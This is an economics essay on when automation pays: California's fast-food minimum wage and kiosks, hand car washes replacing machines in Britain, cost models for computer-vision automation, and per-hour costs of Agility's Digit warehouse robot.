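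Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that after California introduced a $20 fast-food minimum wage, weekly pay for eligible workers rose by 11% and employment did not fall. He used job postings, payroll records and phone-location data on how many workers entered each restaurant (Fortune, 2026). *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) also finds employment effects centred near zero. Its 32 estimates of the percentage change in jobs for each 1% rise in pay run from −0.29 to +0.26. If pay rose by 11%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3% of jobs to a gain of about 3%. That range is consistent with a 2025 estimate by Jeffrey Clemens and two colleagues that the law eliminated about 18,000 fast-food jobs in California, or roughly 3%.

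Dube also finds that the rate at which workers left their jobs fell by 1.7% to 4.2% for each 1% rise in pay. An employer that loses fewer workers spends less on hiring and training, so its full labour cost rises by less than the wage does. The rise from $16 to $20 therefore gives employers less reason to buy a kiosk than it would if turnover had stayed the same.

The studies disagree more clearly about prices. Reich used menu prices from the delivery service DoorDash and found a rise of about 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 item. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose by 3.3% to 3.6% relative to 17 areas elsewhere. (This is Jeffrey Clemens, not the Clemens who studied the bracero programme.) That rise is surprisingly large for a figure that includes restaurants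 the law did not cover. If labour makes up 30% of a chain's costs, an 11% pay rise adds only 3.3% to its total costs, and the average price rise across all restaurants should be smaller. Clemens and colleagues suggest that full-service restaurants raised their prices too and that chains changed how they prepared food and the quality they offered. Grocery prices showed no similar rise, so general inflation in California does not easily explain the result.

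The evidence that the law led restaurants to add kiosks is weaker. Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a team of undergraduates studied more than 100 restaurants. They interviewed owners and managers and examined financial and hiring records (The Washington Times, 2026). They blame the wage for shorter hours, an end to overtime and more automation, including kiosks, mobile apps and AI systems that take drive-through orders (CalMatters, 2026). Employment can hold steady while hours fall, though Reich's figures suggest that the shorter hours did not cancel out the pay rise. But all the restaurants were in California, so the study can't show whether the same chains were adding kiosks just as fast in states where wages had not changed.

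McDonald's was already fitting kiosks across the United States in the 2010s, including in states where the minimum wage was the federal $7.25. If a kiosk costs $4,000 a year, it pays for itself by saving 200 hours of work a year at $20 an hour, 250 hours at $16, or about 550 hours at $7.25, which is an hour and a half a day. A busy restaurant might save 550 hours, so a kiosk could pay for itself there at any of these wages. McDonald's also said that customers ordered a little more when they could take their time at a screen, and a chain has to develop the software only once. California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers may have led quieter restaurants to install kiosks sooner, but many of the busy ones would probably have installed them anyway.

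### How hand washing displaced machines in Britain

British petrol stations had about 9,000 machine car washes in 2000 and 4,200 by about 2015, according to trade figures in Green Flag's *Automatic car washes dying out as the hand car wash cleans up*. Most of the machines were rollovers, in which a frame of spinning brushes moves over a parked car. By then, workers washing cars by hand did about 70% of commercial washes.

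Hand car washes multiplied in Britain after 2004, when several eastern European countries joined the European Union and Britain let their citizens work there. Many of the businesses never registered, so estimates of their number vary widely. The estimates below come from Clark and Colling's *Road-Side Hand Car Washes in the East Midlands*, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Smith Diamante's interview *Alexander Russell (CWA)* and Nottingham Trent University's *New research reveals hand car wash sector is awash with exploitation* (2024).

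| Year | Hand car washes in the UK | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | over 10,000 | Clark and Colling |
| about 2017 | 20,000 | Smith Diamante |
| 2018 | 8,000 to 15,000 | Environmental Audit Committee |
| about 2022 | 7,000 to 8,000 | Smith Diamante |
| 2024 | about 5,000 | Nottingham Trent University |

The number of hand car washes clearly rose and later fell, but the size of both changes is uncertain, and even the starting number is in doubt. Clark and Colling say that there were almost no informal hand washes in 2004. The economics writer Duncan Weldon, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People are Taking the Robots’ Jobs* (2022), says that the number of hand washes grew by 50% between 2003 and 2018 while the number of roller machines halved, which would mean that thousands of hand washes already existed in 2003. The figure of 20,000 comes from the Car Wash Association, a trade body that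 campaigned against unregulated hand washes.

On cost alone, machines should have easily outcompeted hand car washes. The trade magazine Forecourt Trader reported that Kärcher, which makes car-wash machines, put their lifetime cost at 75 to 95 pence a wash, when the average price was £4. In 2018 a supermarket trade group told MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee that a hand wash that obeyed the law had to charge about £6.40 to break even.

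Most hand car washes did not obey the law. Ian Clark told the committee that he and Colling had studied 45 of them in detail and that none paid the minimum wage. Workers received roughly £5.50 an hour, about 15% below the legal minimum of £6.50 at the time. The committee also heard of workers trapped by debts or deprived of their passports, though Clark did not find this typical.

Underpaying workers by 15% isn't enough to explain the lowest prices. Alexander Russell of the Car Wash Association recalls sites that charged £2.50 for five people to clean a car inside and out. If the job took ten minutes, the labour would have cost £5.42 at the minimum wage and £4.60 at 15% below it. These sites must have paid much less, perhaps by not paying workers while they waited for cars. Many hand washes also avoided tax and the cost of proper drains.

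The legal minimum wage rose from £4.85 an hour in late 2004 to £7.83 in 2018, so labour became cheaper only for employers willing to break the law. They could now find people to work for less than the minimum and had little reason to fear an inspector. Clark said that in Munich the authorities would close such a business within a day or two, and that only Britain and Ireland had hand washes in large numbers. Stricter enforcement may explain the difference, but so may the supply of workers, since Germany restricted workers from the new member states until 2011, while Britain and Ireland admitted them from the start.

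Cheap labour displaced machines that garages had already paid for, even though a garage needs to cover only the running costs to keep one going. A machine is cheap per wash only when it is busy. One that costs £15,000 a year to own and maintain costs £1 a wash at 15,000 washes a year and £5 at 3,000. As customers left for hand washes, each remaining machine wash cost more. Some drivers also feared that the brushes would scratch their paint. The Conversation's *The return of the hand car wash and the UK’s productivity puzzle* describes garages where expensive machines stood idle while people queued for a hand wash. Elsewhere, hand-washing crews moved into the bays built for the machines and stayed for up to 15 years. A job that has passed the break-even point can therefore return to people if labour becomes cheap enough.

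### The return of the machines

Hand washing lost its price advantage after 2020. Russell says many illegal sites closed during the pandemic lockdowns, and that many of their workers went home after Britain left the European Union and did not come back. Customers also wanted to pay by card, which leaves a record for the tax authorities. The price of an exterior hand wash rose to £8 or £10, more than a machine wash, and petrol stations began putting machines back into their old bays. In 2025 one petrol-station chain told Forecourt Trader that its machine washes started at £5 and that the remaining hand washes charged much more than before.

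The same chain also credits a government crackdown, but enforcement probably played a small part. MPs called for compulsory licences in 2018, but the government preferred a voluntary scheme, according to ACS, which represents convenience stores. Church Times' *Exploitation likely in most UK hand car washes, study finds* (2024) reports that researchers at Nottingham Trent University still thought more than 90% of hand washes were likely to be employing workers illegally. A shortage of workers and the spread of card payments fit the timing better.

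Some hand washes can also compete within the law. Waves, which operates in supermarket car parks, had 280 sites by Russell's count, and Pickford, Clark and Hunter (2024) say several leading operators follow the rules and make a profit. Those that break the law may face more pressure from the Fair Work Agency, which the government set up in April 2026 to enforce employment law. Business Quarter's *Hundreds named over minimum wage underpayments* (2026) reports that nearly 660 employers from many industries were publicly named for underpaying the minimum wage in the first round of naming since then. If inspectors make car washes pay the legal wage too, more garages will find it worth reinstalling a machine.

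## Computer vision and the share of visual work worth automating

Computer vision, software that works out what an image shows, is cheap per use only when it is used enough times, because nearly all of its cost comes before the first use. Building a system that can spot a cracked weld in a factory can cost millions of dollars, but checking another weld then costs almost nothing.

MIT researchers have made the most detailed estimates yet of the cost of automating individual tasks, focusing on computer vision. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US firms would save money by automating 23% of their visual work, measured by workers' pay. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 11%, even though it allowed for partial automation and the first study did not. Both figures assume that each firm builds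 its own systems. If many firms share one system, most of the work becomes worth automating.

### The cost of fitting a system to one workplace

Engineers usually start with a general model trained on millions of photographs. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on pictures from the workplace, each labelled with the right answer, such as "sound weld" or "cracked weld". The firm has to collect the pictures, pay people to label them, connect the software to its cameras and retrain the system when its products change. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls this customisation the "last mile".

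Svanberg and colleagues take their engineering costs from one IBM project, which cost $1,765,000 to build over six months and $242,840 a year to maintain. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for $1.44 million of the building cost. Running the system costs very little by comparison, since a processor rented for 34 cents an hour can classify about 50 million images an hour.

With costs like these, whether a firm breaks even on automation depends mostly on how much of the work it has. AT&T automated telephone exchanges in large cities first for the same reason.

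### Which tasks count, and how accurate a system must be

Svanberg and colleagues began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations. They narrowed these by hand to 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting finished products or reading X-rays, and found 414 of them in the businesses they studied. They left out driving, because a self-driving car needs much more than a vision system. They also left out reading gauges that a firm could connect directly to a computer, and visual checks that add no cost, such as a prison guard looking for weapons while already searching a cell.

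To determine how accurate a system had to be, the researchers used an online survey site to find people who said they knew each job. They asked for the highest error rate a worker could have and still keep the task, and received an average of nine answers per task. A system that meets this standard is worth as much to the firm as an acceptable worker, so the choice between them depends on cost.

Accuracy is expensive because each improvement takes many more labelled images. The study's cost formula implies

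error rate = c × D^(−0.12)

where D is the number of labelled images and c depends on how hard the task is. To halve the error rate, a firm needs 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as many images. If 10,000 images bring the error rate down to 8%, reaching 4% takes more than 3 million. The survey answers put the price of a labelled image anywhere from nothing, where a firm already keeps records, to about $21.

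The firm should build the system if

B + Σ M / 1.05^t < Σ (1.45 × w × v × n) / 1.05^t

Here B is the cost of building the system, including the images and the first round of training, and M is the yearly cost of maintaining, retraining and running it. The yearly wage is w, the task's share of the job is v, and the number of people in the firm who do that job is n. The factor 1.45 adds benefits to wages. The sums cover the system's expected life of five years, at 5% interest.

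### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a small bakery that could use a camera to check whether ingredients have gone bad. The bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's job, so the bakery can save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year.

The table compares this saving with two estimates of the engineering cost. The lower estimate comes from the same study's "bare-bones" case, which assumes that data and computing are free and that two engineers do the work part-time.

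| | Full project | Bare-bones project |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance each year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Five-year cost in today's money | $2.87 million | $723,000 |
| Five-year saving for five bakers | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 220 | about 55 |

The full project would cost even more because the bakery would also have to pay for images and computing. Counting benefits as well as salaries lowers the break-even point to about 150 bakers, which is still far more than a small bakery has, though an industrial bakery might have enough.

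Even the $14,400 is an optimistic estimate. It represents a total of 12 hours a week across five people, which may be hard to cut from anyone's shift. A baker also sees the ingredients while measuring them, so some of the checking may take no extra time. The 6% comes from O*NET's ratings of how important each task is, which only roughly indicate how long it takes.

### How much visual work a single firm should automate

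Svanberg and colleagues find that 36% of US jobs outside farming include at least one visual task, but only 8% include one that the employer would gain by automating. Most visual tasks take up a small part of the working day. Together they account for 1.6% of pay, and the ones worth automating account for 0.4%. Before rounding, the second figure is 23% of the first.

Large firms account for nearly all of the visual work worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees is bigger than 99.9% of US firms, yet it could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Even a firm the size of Walmart, with 1.6 million US employees, would leave about 15% of its visual tasks to people.

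The 23% share rises surprisingly little under several other assumptions. The researchers separately cut engineering costs to a fifth, halved the price of data and relaxed the required accuracy, and none of these changes raised the share above 33%. If a system were worth twice as much to the firm as the worker it replaced, the share would reach only 30%. With the bare-bones project, it rises to 49%.

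The value of visual work varies enormously from firm to firm. Depending on the task, the most a firm could justify spending on a system ranges from less than $1,000 to at least $100 million. A cost cut of a few per cent therefore makes automation worthwhile only for the few firms that were already close to breaking even. For the same reason, the researchers expect the gap between US taxes on labour and on machines to make little difference here.

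### Cheaper systems and shared systems

Svanberg and colleagues also project that if the cost of whole systems halved every year from its 2022 level, it would fall to a sixteenth of that level by 2026, and half of the visual work would then be worth automating. If it fell by 20% a year instead, it would reach a sixteenth in about 2034, and at 10% a year in about 2048.

Computing was getting about 22% cheaper each year, but it is only part of the cost. Engineers' pay was rising, and Li and colleagues add 21.5% to the cost of the IBM project to bring it up to 2024 prices. As computing gets cheaper, engineering and data make up a larger share of the total cost, so the total falls more slowly than the price of computing.

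Sharing a system among companies makes a bigger difference. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that 88% of visual work would be worth automating if one system did each task for the whole US economy. Most of the gain comes from sharing within an industry. One company can build the system and sell access to the others, as NavTech does with software for classifying diamonds.

The 88% figure holds only if one system can serve everyone who does the task, and often it can't. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, although O*NET treats both as one task. A seller also has to persuade thousands of small firms to use its system, and some won't share the images it needs for training. The researchers therefore expect slow progress. If the number of workers each system covers grows by 5% a year, sharing systems will take decades to have its full effect. At 20%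 a year, much of the work would be automated within about ten years.

### When a machine should do only part of the work

The first study treated automation as all or nothing. Li and colleagues let the firm choose how accurate a system to build, with people doing the remaining work. They therefore need to know how much working time a system of a given accuracy saves.

They measure the work in a visual task by the uncertainty it removes. A zoologist who has to identify an animal from 256 equally likely species needs eight yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. If software narrows the list to eight species, three questions remain. The software has then done five-eighths of the work. In general,

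share of visual working time saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the software has analyzed it, and H_req is the uncertainty left when a worker has done the task to the usual standard. In the example these are 8, 3 and 0. If zoologists normally leave half a question's worth of uncertainty, H_req is 0.5 and the software saves two-thirds of their time. Once H_AI is as low as H_req, the software can do the task without a worker.

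To find out what accuracy costs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned 80 versions of a vision model, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They then fitted a curve to the results, and the table shows its estimates for two sizes of system.

| | Small system | Medium system |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Computing used in training | 1 | 100 times as much |
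| Time saved with 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Time saved with 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

With two categories, using four times as many images and 100 times as much computing saves only another 11% of the working time. The software learns the common cases quickly, and each remaining error takes more effort to remove. The harder task gains more from the larger system because the smaller one leaves so much of the work undone.

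Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, while each further saving in labour is worth about the same. The firm should therefore stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save. The totals in this invented example cover the cost of the system and of any work people still do, in millions of dollars over five years.

| Share of visual work done by the system | Cost of the system | Total if the work costs $3m by hand | Total if it costs $10m | Total if it costs $100m |
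|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | **3.0** | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 80% | 4 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 95% | 5 | 5.2 | **5.5** | 10.0 |
| All | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | **9.0** |

Although the technology and its price are the same for all three firms, the smallest should automate nothing, the middle one 95%, and the largest everything.

### Results for one firm and for the whole economy

Li and colleagues apply this method to the 420 visual tasks from the earlier study, which belong to 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs. They find that 10.8% of visual work is worth automating when firms build their own systems, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms should automate nothing.

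The figure rises to 96.7% when firms in the same narrowly defined industry share a system, and to 99.6% when the whole economy shares one. Full automation accounts for 95.8 points of the 99.6%.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems. When firms share a system, full automation is cheapest for nearly all visual work, because a large enough group of users can pay for the last few points of accuracy. Partial automation should last where a task is too unusual for a shared system or where, for reasons the model leaves out, a person has to make the final decision.

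Visual tasks that software could do take up about 24% of airport security screeners' time. With a system shared across the industry, nearly all of that is worth automating fully, because screeners mostly sort what they see into a few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on such tasks, but only 6% is worth automating, and only partially, because they have to distinguish hundreds of species.

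### Why the estimate fell from 23% to 11%

Li and colleagues' figure is lower more because their method differed than because conditions changed. They ran their survey in 2023 and kept the earlier study's processor price, and computer vision did not become less useful between 2024 and 2026.

For one thing, the second study requires the system to be more accurate. The first study set the limit at the worst error rate an employer would tolerate, while the second sets it at the typical error rate of people doing the job, which is lower.

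The systems are also more expensive. Engineering costs $3.49 million over five years, compared with $2.87 million before, and the firm retrains them every two months instead of once a year. Many tasks need several systems. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle may make 20 checks, and Li and colleagues assume that each needs its own images and training.

The second study also finds smaller labour savings because it counts only the part of each task that depends on sight. A driver, for example, would still have to listen to the engine. The cost of engineering the system stays the same. Allowing partial automation probably raised the estimate, since it suits some firms that could not justify a full system, but not by enough to offset the other changes.

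For a system that serves the whole economy, the second study's figure is 99.6%, compared with 88% in the first. The new curve probably explains much of the difference, because it makes very high accuracy easier to reach. The first study's formula was based on systems that were at most 95% accurate, and about 40% of the tasks needed higher accuracy.

### How reliable the inputs are

The survey respondents whom Li and colleagues call domain experts were paid participants from an online survey site who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. About ten answered for each task. Workers seldom count their own mistakes, and Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that some may have included errors from other parts of the job. A mistaken answer can greatly change the estimated cost of a single system, but it has less effect on the overall share of work worth automating,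 because the engineering cost alone is already too high for most firms.

The descriptions of the tasks are less reliable. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, how many separate checks each task involves, how many categories each check has and how much of the task depends on sight. Five researchers reviewed the answers. The prompt included an example in which a zoologist chooses among 20 to 500 species. The final data list 260 species for that task, exactly halfway, so here the figure seems to come from the researchers' guess. Another entry lists only one category for watching for dangerous people at a checkpoint, which would leave nothing to decide.

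One of the listed costs also looks wrong. The paper gives the processor's speed as four trillion operations an hour, but the first study gives four trillion a second for the same kind of processor. If the calculations used the hourly figure, they greatly overstated the cost of computing. Some firms that should automate fully would then appear to gain more from partial automation, or from none.

The formula for time saved assumes that a person can carry on where the software stops. Its support comes partly from experiments in the 1950s in which people took longer to react when they had more options. But a radiologist may have to study the whole scan again before trusting the software's shortlist. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, partial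 automation saves much less time than the formula implies.

The engineering cost may matter most, but the estimate of it comes from a single project, which used AI to make forecasts, not to interpret images. *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by an overlapping team (Lashkari, Li and colleagues), models the fixed cost as the cost of training, which falls as computing gets cheaper. The paper projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of all employees, will automate visual work by 2035. (The match with the earlier 23%, a share of pay, is a coincidence.) It is hard to see how so many firms could do so if each had to spend $3.49 million on engineers.

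### General models that need no special training

Both studies assume that most firms have to fine-tune a model for each task. General models can now do a good deal of visual work, such as reading a label or describing the damage to a car, from written instructions alone. A firm that uses one this way needs no training images and far less engineering.

In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. They expected progress to slow as training costs rose, but general models have continued to improve quickly. They also pointed out that much workplace knowledge is private. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside model would have been trained on enough images of those parts to recognise them. Private knowledge is still an obstacle, but a smaller one now that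 a firm can give a general model its catalogue along with the photograph.

Li and colleagues left the largest models out of their calculations. They note that such models would easily achieve full automation on tasks of ordinary difficulty, but that most workplace tasks are simple yes-or-no checks that don't justify training one. This is a good reason for a firm not to build a large model, but the firm could still rent one, because the developer has already paid for the training and spreads the cost over all its customers. For simple visual checks, the 11% is therefore probably too low today, and the estimates for shared systems are a better guide.

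Even when the model needs no training, each firm would still have to pay for cameras, installation and testing, and for the model's mistakes.

For the bakery, these smaller costs would decide whether automation is worthwhile. If a camera and a rented model cost $10,000 to set up and $5,000 a year to run, the five-year bill would be about $33,000, half of what the bakery could save. At $30,000 to set up and $10,000 a year, the bill would be about $75,000, more than the bakery could save, and the bakers should keep checking the ingredients themselves.

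## Humanoid robots in warehouses

Whether a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse pays for itself depends mostly on utilisation, the share of the week in which it does useful work. A vision system, by contrast, pays for itself when a firm has enough people doing the same task. In 2026 Agility Robotics, a robot maker in Salem, Oregon, disclosed its prices and cost assumptions before listing on the US stock market. On those figures, its robot costs about half as much per hour as a warehouse worker if it works 120 hours a week, but more than the worker if it works only a single shift, or 40 hours a week.

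### What Digit does

Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape so they can work in buildings laid out for people. Agility's robot, Digit, is about 5 feet 9 inches tall and lifts up to 35 pounds, according to GeekWire. O'Brien (2026) notes in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* that Digit has grippers instead of hands, and that its legs are more like a bird's than a person's.

Digit mainly moves totes, the plastic bins warehouses use to carry goods. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts totes off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Other machines already do most of the carrying there, and Digit transfers totes between them.

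Current Digit robots work behind barriers because they can't detect people nearby. Agility intends the next version, Digit 5, to work among people and lift 50 pounds. The prices below are for Digit 5, which customers will not receive until 2027.

### What an hour of Digit costs

Agility set out two offers for its robot in its S-4, a pre-merger filing with the US securities regulator (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). A buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 to deploy it and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over the five years that Agility expects it to last. A customer who rents pays $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or $535,000 over five years.

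Agility assumes that the robot works 120 hours a week, equivalent to two ten-hour shifts on six days.

| Hours worked a week | Hours in five years | Cost per hour, bought | Cost per hour, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,400 | $38 | $51 |
| 80 | 20,800 | $19 | $26 |
| 120 | 31,200 | $13 | $17 |

The company compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, rising by 5% a year, according to 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. If the worker's cost stays at $30.50, a Digit that works as fast as a person breaks even at about 50 hours a week if bought and 67 if rented. With the 5% rises, the worker costs an average of $33.70 an hour over the five years, and the break-even points fall to 46 and 61 hours.

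These assumptions favour the robot. Private employers' labour costs rose by only 3.3% in the year to June 2026. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) estimates that US hand labourers and material movers, whose median wage is $18.38 an hour, cost their employers $24 to $28 an hour in full. At $26, a bought Digit breaks even at 59 hours a week and a rented one at 79. The $400,000 also leaves out interest. With interest at 8%, the price and deployment fee come to $55,100 a year instead of $44,000, which raises the bought robot's original break-even point from 50 hours a week to 57.

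Digit 5's battery should allow a 120-hour week, since Agility is aiming for 90 minutes of work on a nine-minute charge. The current Digit needs about an hour of charging for every two hours of work, so it can't work more than 112 hours a week. But a warehouse may not have 120 hours of work for it. The robot can replace three full-time workers only at a site where three people do the same task in successive shifts. Sankar points out that a robot capable of 20-hour days may end up in a building that runs one shift in February.

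### If the robot is slower than a person

An hour of robot work replaces an hour of labour only if the robot gets as much done. If C is the robot's cost over five years, h the hours it works each week, s its speed as a fraction of a person's and w the hourly cost of labour, it breaks even when

C = 260 × h × s × w

because five years contain 260 weeks. At $30.50 an hour, the formula gives these results:

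| Speed compared with a person | Break-even hours a week, bought | Break-even hours a week, rented |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 | 67 |
| Three-quarters | 67 | 90 |
| Half | 101 | 135 |
| One-third | 151 | 202 |

A rented Digit that works at a third of a person's speed can never break even, because it would need more than the 168 hours in a week. At 120 hours a week, a bought Digit needs at least 42% of a person's speed to break even, and a rented one needs 56%. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At about half a person's speed and 120 hours a week, a bought Digit could still break even on Agility's assumptions, but a rented one could not.

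Robots can get faster after they start work. In late 2025 the Chinese company Robotera began installing sorting robots at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. They had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests, but at first handled only about 100 at the centre, where the light was dim and many parcels were soft or oddly shaped. By the end of May 2026 they were handling 1,200 an hour, as many as a skilled worker. Engineers had spent about six months adjusting the robots and retraining their software, often working nights alongside them, according to 虎嗅网. That labour is part of the cost of the first site, though later sites may need less of it.

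### The claimed 1.1-year payback

Agility told investors that a customer could recover the upfront cost of a Digit robot in about 1.1 years. The robot costs $200,000 and, working 120 hours a week, would replace $190,320 of labour a year. This calculation leaves out the $20,000 deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. With both included, the payback takes 1.4 years.

The payback period depends much more on the assumed hours than on the missing fees. On one 40-hour shift a week, Digit replaces $63,440 of labour a year. After software and maintenance, the customer saves $27,440 a year and needs eight years to recover $220,000. The robot should have worn out by then. If Digit works 120 hours a week at half a person's speed, the payback period is 3.7 years.

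### Buying, renting and the cost of parts

Renting a Digit costs $135,000 more than buying one over five years, but a renter can stop sooner. After three years, a renter has paid $331,000 and a buyer $328,000, so if a used Digit has no resale value, buying is cheaper only for a customer who keeps the robot for about three years or more. The rent is the same whether the robot works one shift or three, so until the contract ends, a renter pays for idle hours just as a buyer does.

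A short commitment is worth more if robots are about to get cheaper. Parts for the current Digit cost $125,000, and parts for the Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 at launch because it has more sensors and safety computers, according to *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Agility expects the Digit 5's parts cost to fall to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 when it builds 10,000. If Agility passes on much of that saving, a Digit bought in 2027 will lose value quickly. The robot may also not last five years. Sankar suspects that most of the $2.8 million of equipment Agility wrote off in 2025 was older robots.

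Agility rents out a humanoid robot for about $100,000 a year and, by Sankar's calculation, recovers its launch cost in about 21 months. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, sees a mismatch between that rent and the robot's $125,000 worth of parts, but Agility collects the rent every year. Parts, installation and servicing for a Digit 5 cost $240,000 over five years, or about $23 an hour on a single shift, already less than the $30.50 an hour for a worker. If the parts cost $30,000, the robot would cost about $12 an hour.

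Agility therefore has room to cut its prices, though less than these figures imply, because the figures exclude factory wages and research. The company assumes it will spend $115 million on research in 2026 alone. It also has to sell thousands of robots at roughly today's price before it can build them cheaply.

### Why estimates run from $2 to more than $35 an hour

Published estimates of what a humanoid costs per hour mostly differ in what they count and how many hours they assume.

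| Estimate | Cost per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger, a consultancy | $2 | Energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, at large scale |
| JPMorgan | $10 to $12 | About what a $90,000 robot costs on one shift, with maintenance |
| Digit, 120 hours a week | $13 or $17 | Purchase or rent, deployment, software and maintenance |
| Digit, 40 hours a week | $38 or $51 | The same |
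| Reports on early factory use | Over $35 | Robots that work few hours and need a lot of supervision |

The estimate of $2 an hour leaves out the cost of buying or renting the robot, so it should not be compared with a wage. It looks low even as a running cost, because at Agility's prices software and maintenance alone come to almost $6 an hour for a Digit that works 120 hours a week. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, says the $2 includes depreciation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the price of the machine.

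The comparison with JPMorgan's figure uses an example from Minevich. Spreading a robot's $90,000 cost over 10,000 hours gives $9 an hour, and maintenance and other costs bring the total to about $12. If two of these robots are needed to do one person's work, that work costs about $24 an hour.

### What Digits have done so far

Agility reported sales of $1.78 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $174,362 and it sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Sankar found that nearly two-thirds of the 2025 sales went to investors and others with ties to the company. The part of its revenue that includes rent was $213,349, or about 25 months' rent for one Digit 5.

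Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. In its model, two Digit robots would work almost that many hours in five years. Some of the nine sites may not have started using the robots, since the company called them "deployment commitments" in the announcement carried by Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. Those that have started use few robots. Nexithon Technologies counts three at GXO. The car-parts maker Schaeffler says it has three, though Agility's slides say eight, and Toyota's Canadian subsidiary was installing three in April.

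钛媒体 estimates that each robot has worked 720 to 2,400 hours a year, or 14 to 46 hours a week, which is below the break-even point of 50 hours a week. The estimate assumes that each of the nine sites had three to five robots for one to two years. If only some sites were running, each robot there worked longer.

The GXO warehouse provides the best record of output. Digits moved 100,000 totes there between mid-2024 and November 2025, or about 275 per working day. Neither company has published an hourly rate, but Live in the Future reports that a rival wheeled humanoid moved 60 totes an hour in a trial at a Siemens factory in Germany. At that speed, three robots could have moved 275 totes in about an hour and a half, so GXO's robots were either much slower or idle for most of the day.

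At the rent Agility quotes for Digit 5, three robots would have cost $433,500 over those 17 months, or about $4.30 a tote. A worker who costs $30.50 an hour and moves 60 totes an hour costs 51 cents a tote. GXO may have paid less and may have started with fewer than three robots, but even one robot at that rent would have cost about $1.45 a tote.

One Digit robot at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina brings parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them, according to an Agility executive in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). A faster robot would save Schaeffler nothing, but the company would gain from giving the robot a second task to do while it waits.

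BMW has published a fuller account of its robot's working hours than Agility's customers have. A humanoid made by the US company Figure loaded sheet metal at BMW's South Carolina factory for ten hours a day, Monday to Friday. The robot moved over 90,000 parts during the project, which ran for more than 1,250 hours. Agility's Digit would just about break even on that 50-hour week if it kept up with a person. BMW hasn't published what it paid or saved, so outsiders can't tell whether Figure's robot broke even.

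### Why customers keep ordering

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years, Nexithon Technologies reports. GXO is still putting Digits into two more warehouses in early 2027. It also plans to rent up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from another US maker, Apptronik, over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first would arrive in late 2027, only if trials that year meet agreed productivity and safety targets.

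A firm often does better to wait when machine prices are falling, but GXO can use a few robots now to learn which tasks suit them and how to run them safely, and put off a large order until they have been shown to work. 钛媒体 interprets GXO's orders as payment for this experience. GXO also has an agreement with a third maker, Reflex Robotics, so it doesn't depend on Agility's success.

Agility's largest order is conditional too. The company advertises more than $300 million of orders for Digit 5, but they all come from a three-year contract to rent 1,000 robots to one unnamed customer with ties to Agility. The customer takes another batch each time Digit can handle a new use, and receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. In August 2026 Agility expected to deliver the first Digit 5 robots to customers in December, but by October it was promising them for the first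 half of 2027.

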